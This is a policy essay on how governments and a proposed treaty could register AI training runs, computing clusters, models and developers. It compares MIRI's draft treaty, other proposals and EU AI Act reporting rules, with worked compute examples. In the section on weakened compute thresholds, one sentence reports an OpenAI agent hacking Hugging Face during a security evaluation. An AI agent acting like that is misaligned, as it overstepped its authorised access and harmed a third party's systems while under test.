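The ban would cover a training run as large as that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The hypothetical cluster of 50,000 chips would reach the limit in 14 hours. Unless the agency made exceptions, its list of reported runs would include no new frontier models. Hadfield and colleagues wanted governments to see the largest models, whereas MIRI wants the agency to monitor the runs that remain legal, partly so that it can lower the thresholds if smaller runs start to produce more capable models.

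A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which in this draft includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them will be open-weight. States can't recall the open-weight models, but they could stop people from improving them substantially. Read literally, though, the article applies the limit to each run separately. A company could split a forbidden run of 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP into five legal runs of 9 × 10^22, and the agency would have to spot the pattern in the reports.

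Each state would have to report its own training runs and those of "any entity within its jurisdiction". This would include runs in military laboratories as well as those at companies, a point the IDAIS statements left open. Article IV doesn't explain how a company would inform its government, so each state would need a law requiring companies to file the information in time for the state's declaration.

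The declaration would have to contain all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The state would also have to give the agency's staff supervised access to all the training data, with a log of that access and safeguards against copying. The agency could then ask for any other documents. McKernon and colleagues ask for much less in their national registry.

If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, its silence counts as approval. But the agency can extend the period by giving notice that it needs more time, and *Article IV* sets no limit on these extensions. A state that considered the delay excessive could appeal to the agency's director or its Executive Council.

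The agency's powers would continue after the run started. It would approve in advance a set of small changes that the developer could make during the run. It could ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. If it found "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it could pause that run or a whole class of runs, including those in other countries, until it considered them safe.

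The agency would share information about a declared run with other states only if it concluded that the run broke the treaty. It would then give every party enough information to judge for itself. This protects trade secrets, but it also limits how much the reports can reassure rivals. China, for example, could not read American declarations and would have to trust the agency that nothing in them broke the treaty.

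MIRI's commentary describes the middle band as "reporting but not approval", but the treaty text lets the agency deny a run if its staff don't get sufficient access to the data. The rule on silence also makes sense only if a run needs approval. The agency could even block a run without ever refusing it, by repeatedly extending the review. This is much closer to licensing than to registration, and a government that relied on the commentary would be agreeing to more than it realised. The only ground for refusal in the text is insufficient access to data, so it is unclear whether the agency could turn down a fully documented run that it considered too dangerous.

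### Article V: computing clusters

Reports of training runs are hard to check if nobody knows where the chips are, so Article V creates a second registry, for computing clusters. It covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which MIRI uses as its unit of measurement. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The threshold is low for a company, since three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed it if they were in the same building. Chips in different buildings also count as one cluster if a fast connection links them or they work together on the same task.

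Each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find its clusters, move them into facilities declared to the agency, and submit a register of them. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. The state would have to update it at least every 90 days and give the agency 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. It would also have to treat broken chips as working ones until the agency certified their destruction.

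The cluster registry supports the ban on large runs better than it supports the duty to report smaller ones. A cluster of exactly 16 H100s could go unregistered. At 40 per cent of its capacity, it would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes a banned run on unregistered chips impractical. But the same cluster would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. MIRI's estimate of about a week is consistent with chips running at full speed. For small runs on small clusters, the agency would depend largely on developers and states to report honestly.

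States would probably find locations the hardest part of the register to disclose, since saboteurs could use them. MIRI treats the same vulnerability as an advantage. Its web draft's commentary argues that concentrated chips would be easier for states to destroy if their owner persisted in breaking the treaty, and mentions the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States struck in June 2025. The November paper's commentary on Article V omits the Iranian example and refers to disabling chips instead of destroying them, but the register would still contain their locations.

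### An example

Suppose that a French company wants to train a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and that France has joined the treaty. The company has 512 H100 chips, each capable of 990 teraFLOP/s (9.9 × 10^14 operations per second), and gets 40 per cent of that capacity in practice:

5 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ (512 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4) ≈ 2.47 million seconds ≈ 28.5 days

The run is half the threshold for the ban and 50 times the threshold for reporting. It is legal only because the model is new, since a company that used the same amount of computation to improve an existing open-weight model would use five times the post-training limit.

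The agency should already know about the cluster, which is 32 times the registration threshold. France would have listed it in its register and given notice before the chips arrived. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $16 million, so the company is not one of the giants that most registry proposals are meant to cover.

The company would first give the French authorities its code and its estimate of the computation, and arrange for the agency's staff to examine its data. France would then report the run to the agency. If France did so on 1 March and heard nothing, the company could start on 31 March and finish in the last days of April, so the wait would be slightly longer than the run. If the agency asked for more time on 30 March, the company would have no fixed starting date. The draft also does not specify whether a new 30-day period would begin if the company later wanted to make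 a change that the agency had not approved in advance.

Under the November paper, the company could start on 31 March only if an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the French data centre, had approved the run in writing. A lack of objections would not be enough. Either inspector could refuse or demand changes, and they would have no deadline. They would also check that the code used only techniques from an approved list, so a company that invented a better training method could not use it until the coalition's technical body added it to the list.

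### How the two versions differ

The November paper keeps the thresholds, the 120-day deadline and the 90-day updates. It changes who decides and who sees the reports.

| | Web draft | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | International Superintelligence Agency | Coalition Technical Body |
| Who oversees that body | A 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council | A council of the United States and China, each with a veto |
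| How a run gets approval | The agency approves it or stays silent for 30 days | American and Chinese inspectors approve it in writing, on site |
| Training methods | Article IV sets no list | Only techniques on an approved list |
| Who else sees a declaration | Nobody, unless the run breaks the treaty | The United States and China |
| Which clusters states register | More computing capacity than 16 H100s | More computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s |
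| Moving chips | 14 days' notice, with a chance to observe | 14 days' notice and approval |

Under these changes, the United States and China would no longer have to trust an agency's judgement of each other's runs, because they would see the declarations themselves and have inspectors on site. That makes the paper's version more credible between the two countries that matter most. But France, for example, would have to open its companies' projects to both of them, while Article IV gives it no right to see theirs. MIRI expects other states to join anyway, because of the two countries' influence, the promise of access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions if necessary. A French government might still reasonably object to giving two competitors a veto over its AI industry.

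In both versions, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This power matters because the thresholds would soon be out of date. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that continued for four years, a run of 10^22 FLOP could produce a model that would have taken about 8 × 10^23 FLOP when the states signed. To address this, MIRI would also restrict research into better algorithms, which goes well beyond what a registry needs.

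### Other ways to limit the largest runs

Before MIRI's draft, Miotti and Wasil (2023) also proposed a ceiling on training. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* calls for a ban on AI development above an agreed amount of computation, and for negotiations to set up an international agency to enforce it. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil suggest a cap of 10^21 FLOP, which states would review at least once a year in Geneva. The French company's cluster would reach that cap in 82 minutes. If developers had to report runs just below a cap this low, an agency would receive a great many reports about very small runs, so it would probably learn more from monitoring the chips.

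In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would concentrate the most advanced AI development in one international institution. A related policy paper by Miotti and Wasil would allow only the consortium to train models above 10^24 FLOP. Everyone else would face the same ceiling that MIRI proposes, but frontier development would continue within the consortium, where member states could presumably follow it without a registry.

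A comment on the forum LessWrong, *A few comments on the proposed treaty*, objects to this exemption. It argues that if nobody knows how to build such systems safely, the danger is the same whether a company, an army or an international body builds them. If the threshold were low enough to cross safely, states would be tempted to cross it for their own projects, and crossing a higher one would be unsafe for the consortium too. The objection is strong if the main danger is loss of control, but weaker if the danger comes from competition, since a consortium with no rivals would have less reason to hurry. Scholefield and colleagues also decline to exempt an international research institute from their treaty.

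*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti, Bilge and two co-authors, also recommends computation as a measure. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the plan uses computation rather than the number of parameters because authorities can monitor computation more easily, and it leaves measures based on training data for future work.

### Drafts that allow frontier development to continue

If a treaty bans the largest training runs, the reports cover the smaller runs that remain legal. Officials most need reports on the largest runs when a treaty lets frontier development continue under supervision.

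Scholefield and two colleagues proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2025. It grew out of an article in *Time* by the Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the three work. In *New AI Safety Treaty Paper Out*, the organisation says a pause would begin when government AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Until then, companies could train models of any size. The institutes would test models above a compute threshold at intervals during development, and auditors would examine the developers' security and management.

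The treaty would require cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, to report to a designated authority, "to the best of their ability", how much computation their customers used. The recommendations don't specify whether this authority would be national or international, and they leave the safety institutes to set and revise the threshold. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

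If the French company rented its 512 chips, the provider would therefore report their use, and the company would have no explicit duty to announce the run in advance. If it owned the chips, there would be no provider to report their use. The authorities might still find the cluster through the treaty's other measures, which include reports of hardware sales, energy monitoring and inspections. But the treaty also requires tests during development, and an institute can't test a model at agreed intervals unless it knows that training has begun. Some form of advance notice seems necessary, and a treaty based on this proposal should state who must give it.

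*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* fills part of this gap. Its plan for national regulation includes risk assessments, approval in advance and reports on how data centres are used. States could import advanced chips only if the plan's international agency had certified their rules. States that have to import their chips would therefore have a much stronger reason to comply than the Venice scientists offered.

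The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges (2024), by Cass-Beggs and others, is less specific because states that adopt a framework convention first agree on general aims and institutions, then negotiate detailed protocols later. The paper lists nine possible protocols and proposes two risk levels instead of a FLOP figure. A joint international laboratory would develop models above the "tolerable" risk level, and states would prohibit development above the "unacceptable" level until adequate safety measures existed.

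These levels describe what people worry about better than a FLOP figure does. But they would be hard to apply before a run, like the capability threshold in the first IDAIS statement, so a protocol on reporting would almost certainly need a simpler test.

Scholefield and colleagues describe thresholds or institutions for three proposals, the consortium, *A Narrow Path* and the Framework Convention, but do not mention a duty to report training runs in any of them. Their review is short and could easily have left out such a clause. All three proposals would need some way for an authority to learn about large runs, because it cannot apply a threshold to a run it does not know about.

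In the most recent proposal, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. Reporting would thus support limits on development, as in MIRI's draft, although a constraint need not be a complete ban.

### Would states accept a ban?

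The main objection to MIRI's treaty is that the states it depends on would never sign it. MIRI concedes much of this in the November paper, acknowledging that the United States and China were not concerned enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. It also acknowledges that the treaty has drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and verification might leak sensitive information. MIRI argues that leaders would accept these drawbacks if they understood the danger, since even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should make them act.

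*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a presentation of the treaty published by FAR AI, adds two arguments. The first is that states have accepted similar measures before, for example in nuclear arms control. The second is that states would have less reason to cheat than they do with nuclear weapons, because a bomb gives its owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its makers too. The second argument is more important, but it only persuades governments that already believe superintelligence can't be controlled. A government that expects to control it will see a decisive advantage in building it, and so will have a strong reason to cheat.

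Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Even if they are right, each country still needs confidence that the other is restraining itself, and the web draft's secrecy rule would make that confidence harder to gain.

The two versions of MIRI's draft treaty differ on whether states should begin with smaller steps. In the web draft, MIRI advises against this because it considers the situation already out of hand. In the November paper, it proposes reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The staged plan is more realistic. It also makes the treaty more relevant to governments that want only a registry, which MIRI would consider far too little. Those governments could agree to exchange information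 about training runs without first agreeing to stop them.

MIRI also responds to the concern that its treaty would help authoritarian governments. It admits that states could abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers, but argues that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. It suggests safeguards such as narrow legal powers and shared control between states. This defence is much weaker if superintelligence is unlikely, because the surveillance would then bring little benefit.

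### Could supervisors tell when to stop?

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty faces the opposite objection, that it allows too much, because it relies on safety institutes to recognise an unacceptable risk in time. MIRI argues in the November paper that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so states should set conservative limits in advance. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments also have to control who runs it, which is harder than preventing the training. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) also argues against relying on tests before release, and says that only an international prohibition would be enough.

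Since tests can't prove a model safe, Scholefield and colleagues would combine them with audits of security and management. Institutes could also ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level. They add that auditors already do similar work in other dangerous industries, so governments could begin soon. This is a good argument for starting, but it doesn't fully answer MIRI, because an audit can show that a company manages its risks carefully even if the company is wrong about what its model can do.

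The timing of reports makes the problem worse. If an institute learned about the French company's run from a cloud provider's monthly usage figures, the 28.5 days of training could end before anyone tested the model.

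## Should a registry list models, training runs, computing clusters or companies?

How early governments hear about a model, and how much they learn about it, depends on what they register. The proposals so far differ on whether to register models, the training runs that produce them, the computing clusters that carry out the runs, or the companies that pay for the work and are legally responsible for it.

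Suppose a company has a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips and gets 40 per cent of their capacity in practice:

20,000 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days

The cluster performs about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a full year. The company uses it for twelve separate month-long runs. Every run passes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its 15th day, and none passes 10^26. A single continuous run would pass 10^26 on day 147.

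| What governments register | Entries for this company | Earliest useful entry | What the entries would miss | Who could check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Up to 12 at 10^25 | At release, or earlier if the law covers internal use | Failed runs, and unreleased models if the duty begins at release | Customers can look up an entry; testers can examine the model |
| Training runs | 12 at 10^25, none at 10^26 | Before the run starts | Small runs that improve an existing model, and all later use | Inspectors with access to chips and logs |
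| Computing clusters | 1, or 20,000 if each chip has an entry | When the chips arrive | What the chips are doing | Inspectors on site, with chip makers' sales records |
| Companies | 1 or none, depending on its spending | When the company plans its budget | Individual runs, unless the company must report them too | Auditors with access to the accounts |

The number of entries also depends on how officials add up computation. The twelve runs might produce twelve models or be twelve stages in training one. The EU's threshold applies to the cumulative computation behind a model, according to the European Commission's guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025). Counted this way, a single model trained in stages would pass 10^26 FLOP in the fifth month. A registry of runs with the same threshold would still have no entries at the end of the year, unless its rules required the company to add together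 all the runs on one model.

### Models and training runs

The best argument for registering models is that people use and misuse them long after training. If a criminal in Brazil attacks a hospital using a model trained in France, the Brazilian police need to know whose model it is, and the address of the data centre won't help them much. McKernon and colleagues expect their national registries to help governments share information quickly across borders in such an emergency. They also compare a model registry to company registration, which requires each company to name an agent to receive court papers. A model can also outlast its cluster, since the company may sell its chips after three years while copies of an open-weight model still circulate.

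It is harder to say where one model ends and another begins. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, developers can make a new model by adjusting or combining old ones, or by adding software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Adjusting a model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI through its chips. For a model from one of the twelve runs, that would be about seven hours' work on the example cluster. The "families" that McKernon and colleagues propose would reduce paperwork, but officials would still have to decide which changes matter.

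Registering runs gives governments earlier warning. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield, proposes that developers notify the government before a frontier run. Belfield expects the burden to be light because only a few companies can do such runs, and each does one or two a year. That is a fair description of the largest runs, but the company in the example would file twelve times a year, so the burden depends on the threshold.

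Runs have unclear boundaries too. If the third run crashes on day 20 and the company restarts it from a checkpoint saved on day 15, the cluster will spend 35 days on a 30-day run. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the filing should include the five lost days. They also ask, among other things, whether to count the computation used to generate artificial training data or to try an experimental technique that didn't work. Some future models may keep learning while customers use them, in which case the run would never really end.

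Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators can answer these questions, but worry that different American states would answer them differently. The problem would be worse in an international registry, where a run might count in France but not in China even though both had agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Countries would need a common annex on how to count FLOP, and could sensibly start from the Commission's guidelines, which include one.

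### Clusters and chips

A cluster exists before the runs that use it, and it stays in the registry whatever its owner uses it for. This is a considerable advantage, because most AI computation doesn't go into training models for release. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume that such training takes 40 per cent of AI computation in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that. The rest includes research experiments and answering users. These shares come from another forecast and may be wrong, but they suggest that a registry of released models would miss most AI computation.

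Governments could also learn about clusters from the companies that supply their chips. Belfield notes that each nuclear good on one international control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

Some advocates want an international non-profit organisation to keep a register of individual AI chips and their owners. They argue that chips are much easier to track than the other ingredients of AI, since anyone can download public training data or read about new algorithms in a journal. The manufacturer would give each chip an identifier that is difficult to remove or forge, and report that identifier to the register. Buyer and seller would both confirm every sale. Cloud providers would report who was renting their chips, and owners would report chips that they had lost or destroyed. The organisation would remove chips sold in small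 numbers to people such as video gamers, keeping only a record of the sale.

The most original part of the plan is a refundable deposit. The manufacturer would pay perhaps 5 per cent of each chip's price, and the current owner would get the money back over five years if the entry stayed accurate. At the 2025 price in MIRI's draft treaty, the 20,000 chips would cost about $625 million, so the deposit would be about $31 million. The scheme would need agreement at only one stage of the supply chain, which should be easier than a treaty among every country that uses AI chips. Belfield also starts with unique identifiers and a chip registry, then adds records of each change of owner and random audits.

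The advocates would make the register public by default. Publishing ownership is less dangerous than publishing addresses, but a rival could still see from the totals how much computing power a company or an army had. States would probably want to keep at least their military chips confidential.

A registry of chips or clusters can show who is able to train a large model, but not who is training one. The example company's entries would be identical whether it trained twelve models, trained one very large model, or spent the year running a chatbot. MIRI's draft treaty therefore has a second registry for training runs. Manufacturers might also design chips that fall outside the definition of an AI chip, as Nvidia did when it developed the H800 and H20 to get around US export controls on sales to China.

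### Companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the strongest case for regulating companies in a paper they published with the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025. They would apply frontier AI rules to any organisation that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one, though the figure is only an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American companies produce frontier systems.

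Ball and Ramakrishnan compare medicines with banking. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so officials can approve each product. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, which is why many rules apply to the bank as a whole. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because some of the dangers don't come from a particular model. For example, a foreign spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems.

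Regulating the company also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. A company might have to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or using. It might also have to disclose, between those reports, any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable. These duties would apply to unreleased models too.

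The obvious way for a developer to escape would be to divide its spending among several small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat linked companies as one in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that evasion would be easy to notice in such a small industry. This is convincing within one country, but a developer with subsidiaries in four countries would be harder to deal with. An international registry would have to record the parent company as well as the local one.

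The spending test is less convincing when applied to the example. Even if the company bought all its chips in one year and counted the full price, it would need another $375 million in salaries, electricity and other costs to reach $1 billion. If it had bought the chips earlier, it might spend much less. The company could therefore exceed the EU's threshold twelve times in a year without meeting the spending test. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a mixed test, which covers any developer that has used 10^26 FLOP, or spent $100 million on computation, to train a single model. If the twelve runs produced twelve separate models, the company would probably not meet that test either.

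The list of company names would be the least valuable part of an international registry, because foreign governments can already identify the leading AI companies from the news. They would learn more from the reports those companies had to submit. They might learn nothing about government laboratories unless states agreed to list those too.

### What has weakened training computation as a test

Most proposals use training computation to decide which models and runs to list. Since late 2024, developers have become better at producing capable models without using more training computation.

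The change became obvious in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Developers used to spend about 99 per cent of their training computation on pre-training. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers thought that training after pre-training took 10 to 20 per cent and expected the share to rise.

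Part of this problem is fairly easy to fix by counting the compute used in reinforcement learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan use "training compute" to mean only the computation before that stage, so some of their criticism doesn't apply to a cumulative threshold like the EU's, which can include both stages. But if reinforcement learning adds more capability per FLOP than pre-training does, even a correct total will understate the model's capability.

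Small models are a more serious problem. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, describes this as highly effective and often better than applying reinforcement learning directly to the small model. In a related method, a model learns from its own answers, with feedback on each word or fragment. This method reaches the same level of reasoning as reinforcement learning with a tenth to a hundredth of the computation. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) also finds that distillation takes less computation and usually works better, but it only considers models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

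OpenAI's models show how a compute threshold can miss a capable small model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, thinks the full-size o1 used more than 10^25 FLOP and that o3-mini, released a few months later, probably used less. o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding, but a registry with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably have listed only o1. Distillation requires a capable original model, though, which will often be in the registry already. Officials would know about that model but not how many small models had been distilled from it.

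Developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computation each time someone uses it. The technical guide considers this roughly interchangeable with training computation on hard reasoning problems. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has compared the gain to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency, although he said this in a public talk about his own company's method. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 review of compute thresholds, finds that no existing threshold creates any duty for computation at the time of use.

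The company in the example could stop a training run after 14 days, just below 10^25 FLOP, and spend the other 351 days of the year running the model with long chains of reasoning. Those 351 days would take 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but a registry of models or runs with that threshold would show none of it, while a registry of clusters would still list the cluster.

Better algorithms have a similar but slower effect. If the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, as MIRI's paper assumes, one of the month-long runs would match today's 10^26 run in about a year and a half. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between computation and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers fixed thresholds short-sighted.

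Finally, companies now have powerful models that the public can't use. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos in 2026, it restricted the model to vetted partners because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. Under the 2024 design, Anthropic might not have had to register it. Anthropic announced the model, but another developer could secretly use a similar one for its own research or to trade on financial markets.

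Testing can be dangerous too. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) hacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The gap in registration before release has nothing to do with computation, and legislators could close it by requiring registration before internal use.

### The case for keeping a compute threshold

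Defenders of compute thresholds still reply, with good reason, that computation can be measured before a model exists. Belfield points out that developers often discover a model's capabilities only after training, when thieves may already have copied it. But developers have to reserve their chips in advance. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the preamble to the EU's AI Act likewise says that training takes a great deal of planning, including the allocation of computing resources, so developers should know beforehand that they will pass the threshold.

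A test based on dangerous capabilities would also give companies a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this argument even though they oppose compute thresholds, and they admit that nobody has found a better measure based on the model itself. *Beyond Training* concludes that thresholds are useful for a first selection of models during training, but not for governing what happens afterwards.

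This is enough to justify a threshold in a registry, where including a harmless run takes only a form and some officials' time. It doesn't justify relying on the threshold alone, because a threshold increasingly misses runs that could be dangerous. Belfield's whole plan depends on the most capable models continuing to need more and more computation. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved a great deal or developers could spread a run over many distant sites.

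Governments can revise a threshold, but they may be slow to do so. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the Act's threshold when necessary. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments.

### How many models are above the thresholds?

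In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 public models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and it could not rule out that another 22 had reached that level. It put only two above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, from the American company xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

The totals will have risen a lot since then. Kumar and Manning's central forecast is 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, with a range of 12 to 38. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 by the start of 2027, but 10 if investment is much weaker than expected and 80 if it is much stronger. For 10^25, Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306. Steady growth from Epoch's 33 to 165 would give about 60 in October 2026. Starting from all 55 possible models and growing towards 306 would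 give about 105.

A reasonable estimate for October 2026 is therefore between 50 and 100 public models above 10^25 FLOP, and around 20 above 10^26. The second figure could easily be 10 or 40. Both estimates are extrapolations from old counts and leave out unannounced models.

Closed models are the main source of uncertainty in the counts, because their developers rarely publish how much computation they used in training. Epoch gives its highest precision rating to only nine of the 33 estimates, and none of those is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. For many of the others, Epoch inferred the computation from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known figures, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU's threshold, but the true figure of 7.9 × 10^24 is below it. The method doesn't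 work for models like o1, because their scores also depend on computation at the time of use. In Epoch's main database, the label "speculative" means the true figure may be up to 30 times higher or lower.

The number of runs is even less certain. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A registry of runs might list the two separately, along with failed attempts that the public never heard about and that no outside organisation can count.

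To keep the list short, Kumar and Manning suggest setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest run to date, so that it rises as runs grow. It would then cover about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, which a small office could handle. The EU's evaluation unit, for example, has 36 staff, according to Stan. But companies can't calculate the threshold if the size of the largest run is secret. Officials would have to calculate it from the registry's own filings, and publishing it would reveal roughly how large that run was.

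### Linking the records

A registry can list more than one kind of unit. The 2024 design already puts the developer's name and the combined speed of its clusters in each model's entry. A fuller version would have separate records for companies, clusters, runs and models, linked by reference numbers.

The company in the example would have one entry for itself and one for its cluster. Before each run, it would add an entry with the cluster's number, the starting date and the planned FLOP. Each model's entry would then list the runs that produced it. If the first five runs were stages of one model, officials would see the model's total pass 10^26 FLOP in the fifth month. If the company later distilled that model into a smaller one, it would have to list the original as the smaller model's teacher, however little computation the distillation took. Officials could also compare the runs with the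 cluster's capacity and ask about any months the runs didn't account for.

Linking also lets a government use more than one test to decide who must register. It could include every company that met the spending test and every organisation with a large enough cluster. The example company would have to register because of its cluster, even though it would not meet the spending test. It would then have to report all substantial runs and any important model it used internally, so stopping a run just below 10^25 FLOP would no longer keep a model out of the registry.

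The paperwork would be manageable. With twelve runs and three models, the company would have 17 entries in a year. Separate entries for 20,000 chips would be excessive if the cluster's entry already gave their number and type. Security is a bigger concern, because a thief who obtained the linked records would learn which building held which model and how the company had made it. States could keep addresses in their national records and give the international body only a code, the country and the cluster's capacity. But the body would then have to ask the state for the address before sending inspectors.

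If states could agree on only one list, a list of clusters would reassure rivals most. It would cover internal models and heavy computation when models are used, and inspectors could count the chips. If the registry also listed runs, governments would learn what the clusters were for early enough to arrange tests. The most practical international design is therefore probably a record of clusters and runs that names the responsible company or government laboratory in every entry. Model entries could stay in national registries, where customers and courts would use them most.

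## What must AI developers already report to governments?

As of December 2026, only the European Union has a law in force that clearly requires some developers to report a large training run before it ends. New York will require companies to register from 1 January 2027, but they will not have to register individual runs. California, Illinois, China and South Korea also require reports, mostly about finished models or services on sale to the public. The US federal government required reports on both training runs and computing clusters until Donald Trump revoked the requirement on his first day back in office.

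Applying the laws to the same run makes them easier to compare. Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a company reserves 50,000 chips for the imaginary run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Training starts on 1 March 2027, passes 10^25 FLOP on 6 March and 10^26 on 27 April, and ends on 8 June. The company, whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year, uses the model internally during the summer and releases it in Europe and the United States on 1 September.

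### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training at this level cost tens of millions of euros. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

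Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers plan large runs in advance, according to the Act's preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), so the second trigger gives the Commission early warning.

In the example, the company knew on 1 December that its run would reach 17 times the threshold, so it would have to notify the Commission by 15 December, eleven weeks before training began. If it denied having known, it could wait until 20 March, two weeks after the run passed 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would still be notified by day 20 of the 100-day run.

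The notification only has to show that the model meets the condition. Article 52 doesn't require the starting date, the location of the chips or the training data. The developer can argue at the same time that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the developer has to wait six months and produce new evidence before asking again. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for developers whose models are classified as posing systemic risk, including assessing and reducing risks and reporting serious incidents.

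The main gap is models that a company does not release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that point. According to the Act's preamble, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only helped the company's own researchers would probably fall outside the Act.

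This exclusion is hard to reconcile with early notice, since every model is still in development when its developer first knows how large it will be. The Commission's 2025 guidelines support early notice because they count a model's life from the start of its main pre-training run. The most sensible reading is that a company must notify early if it intends to sell the model in Europe, and need not notify at all if it intends to keep the model to itself. But a company can change its mind, and officials would struggle to prove what it originally intended.

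The duty to notify has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

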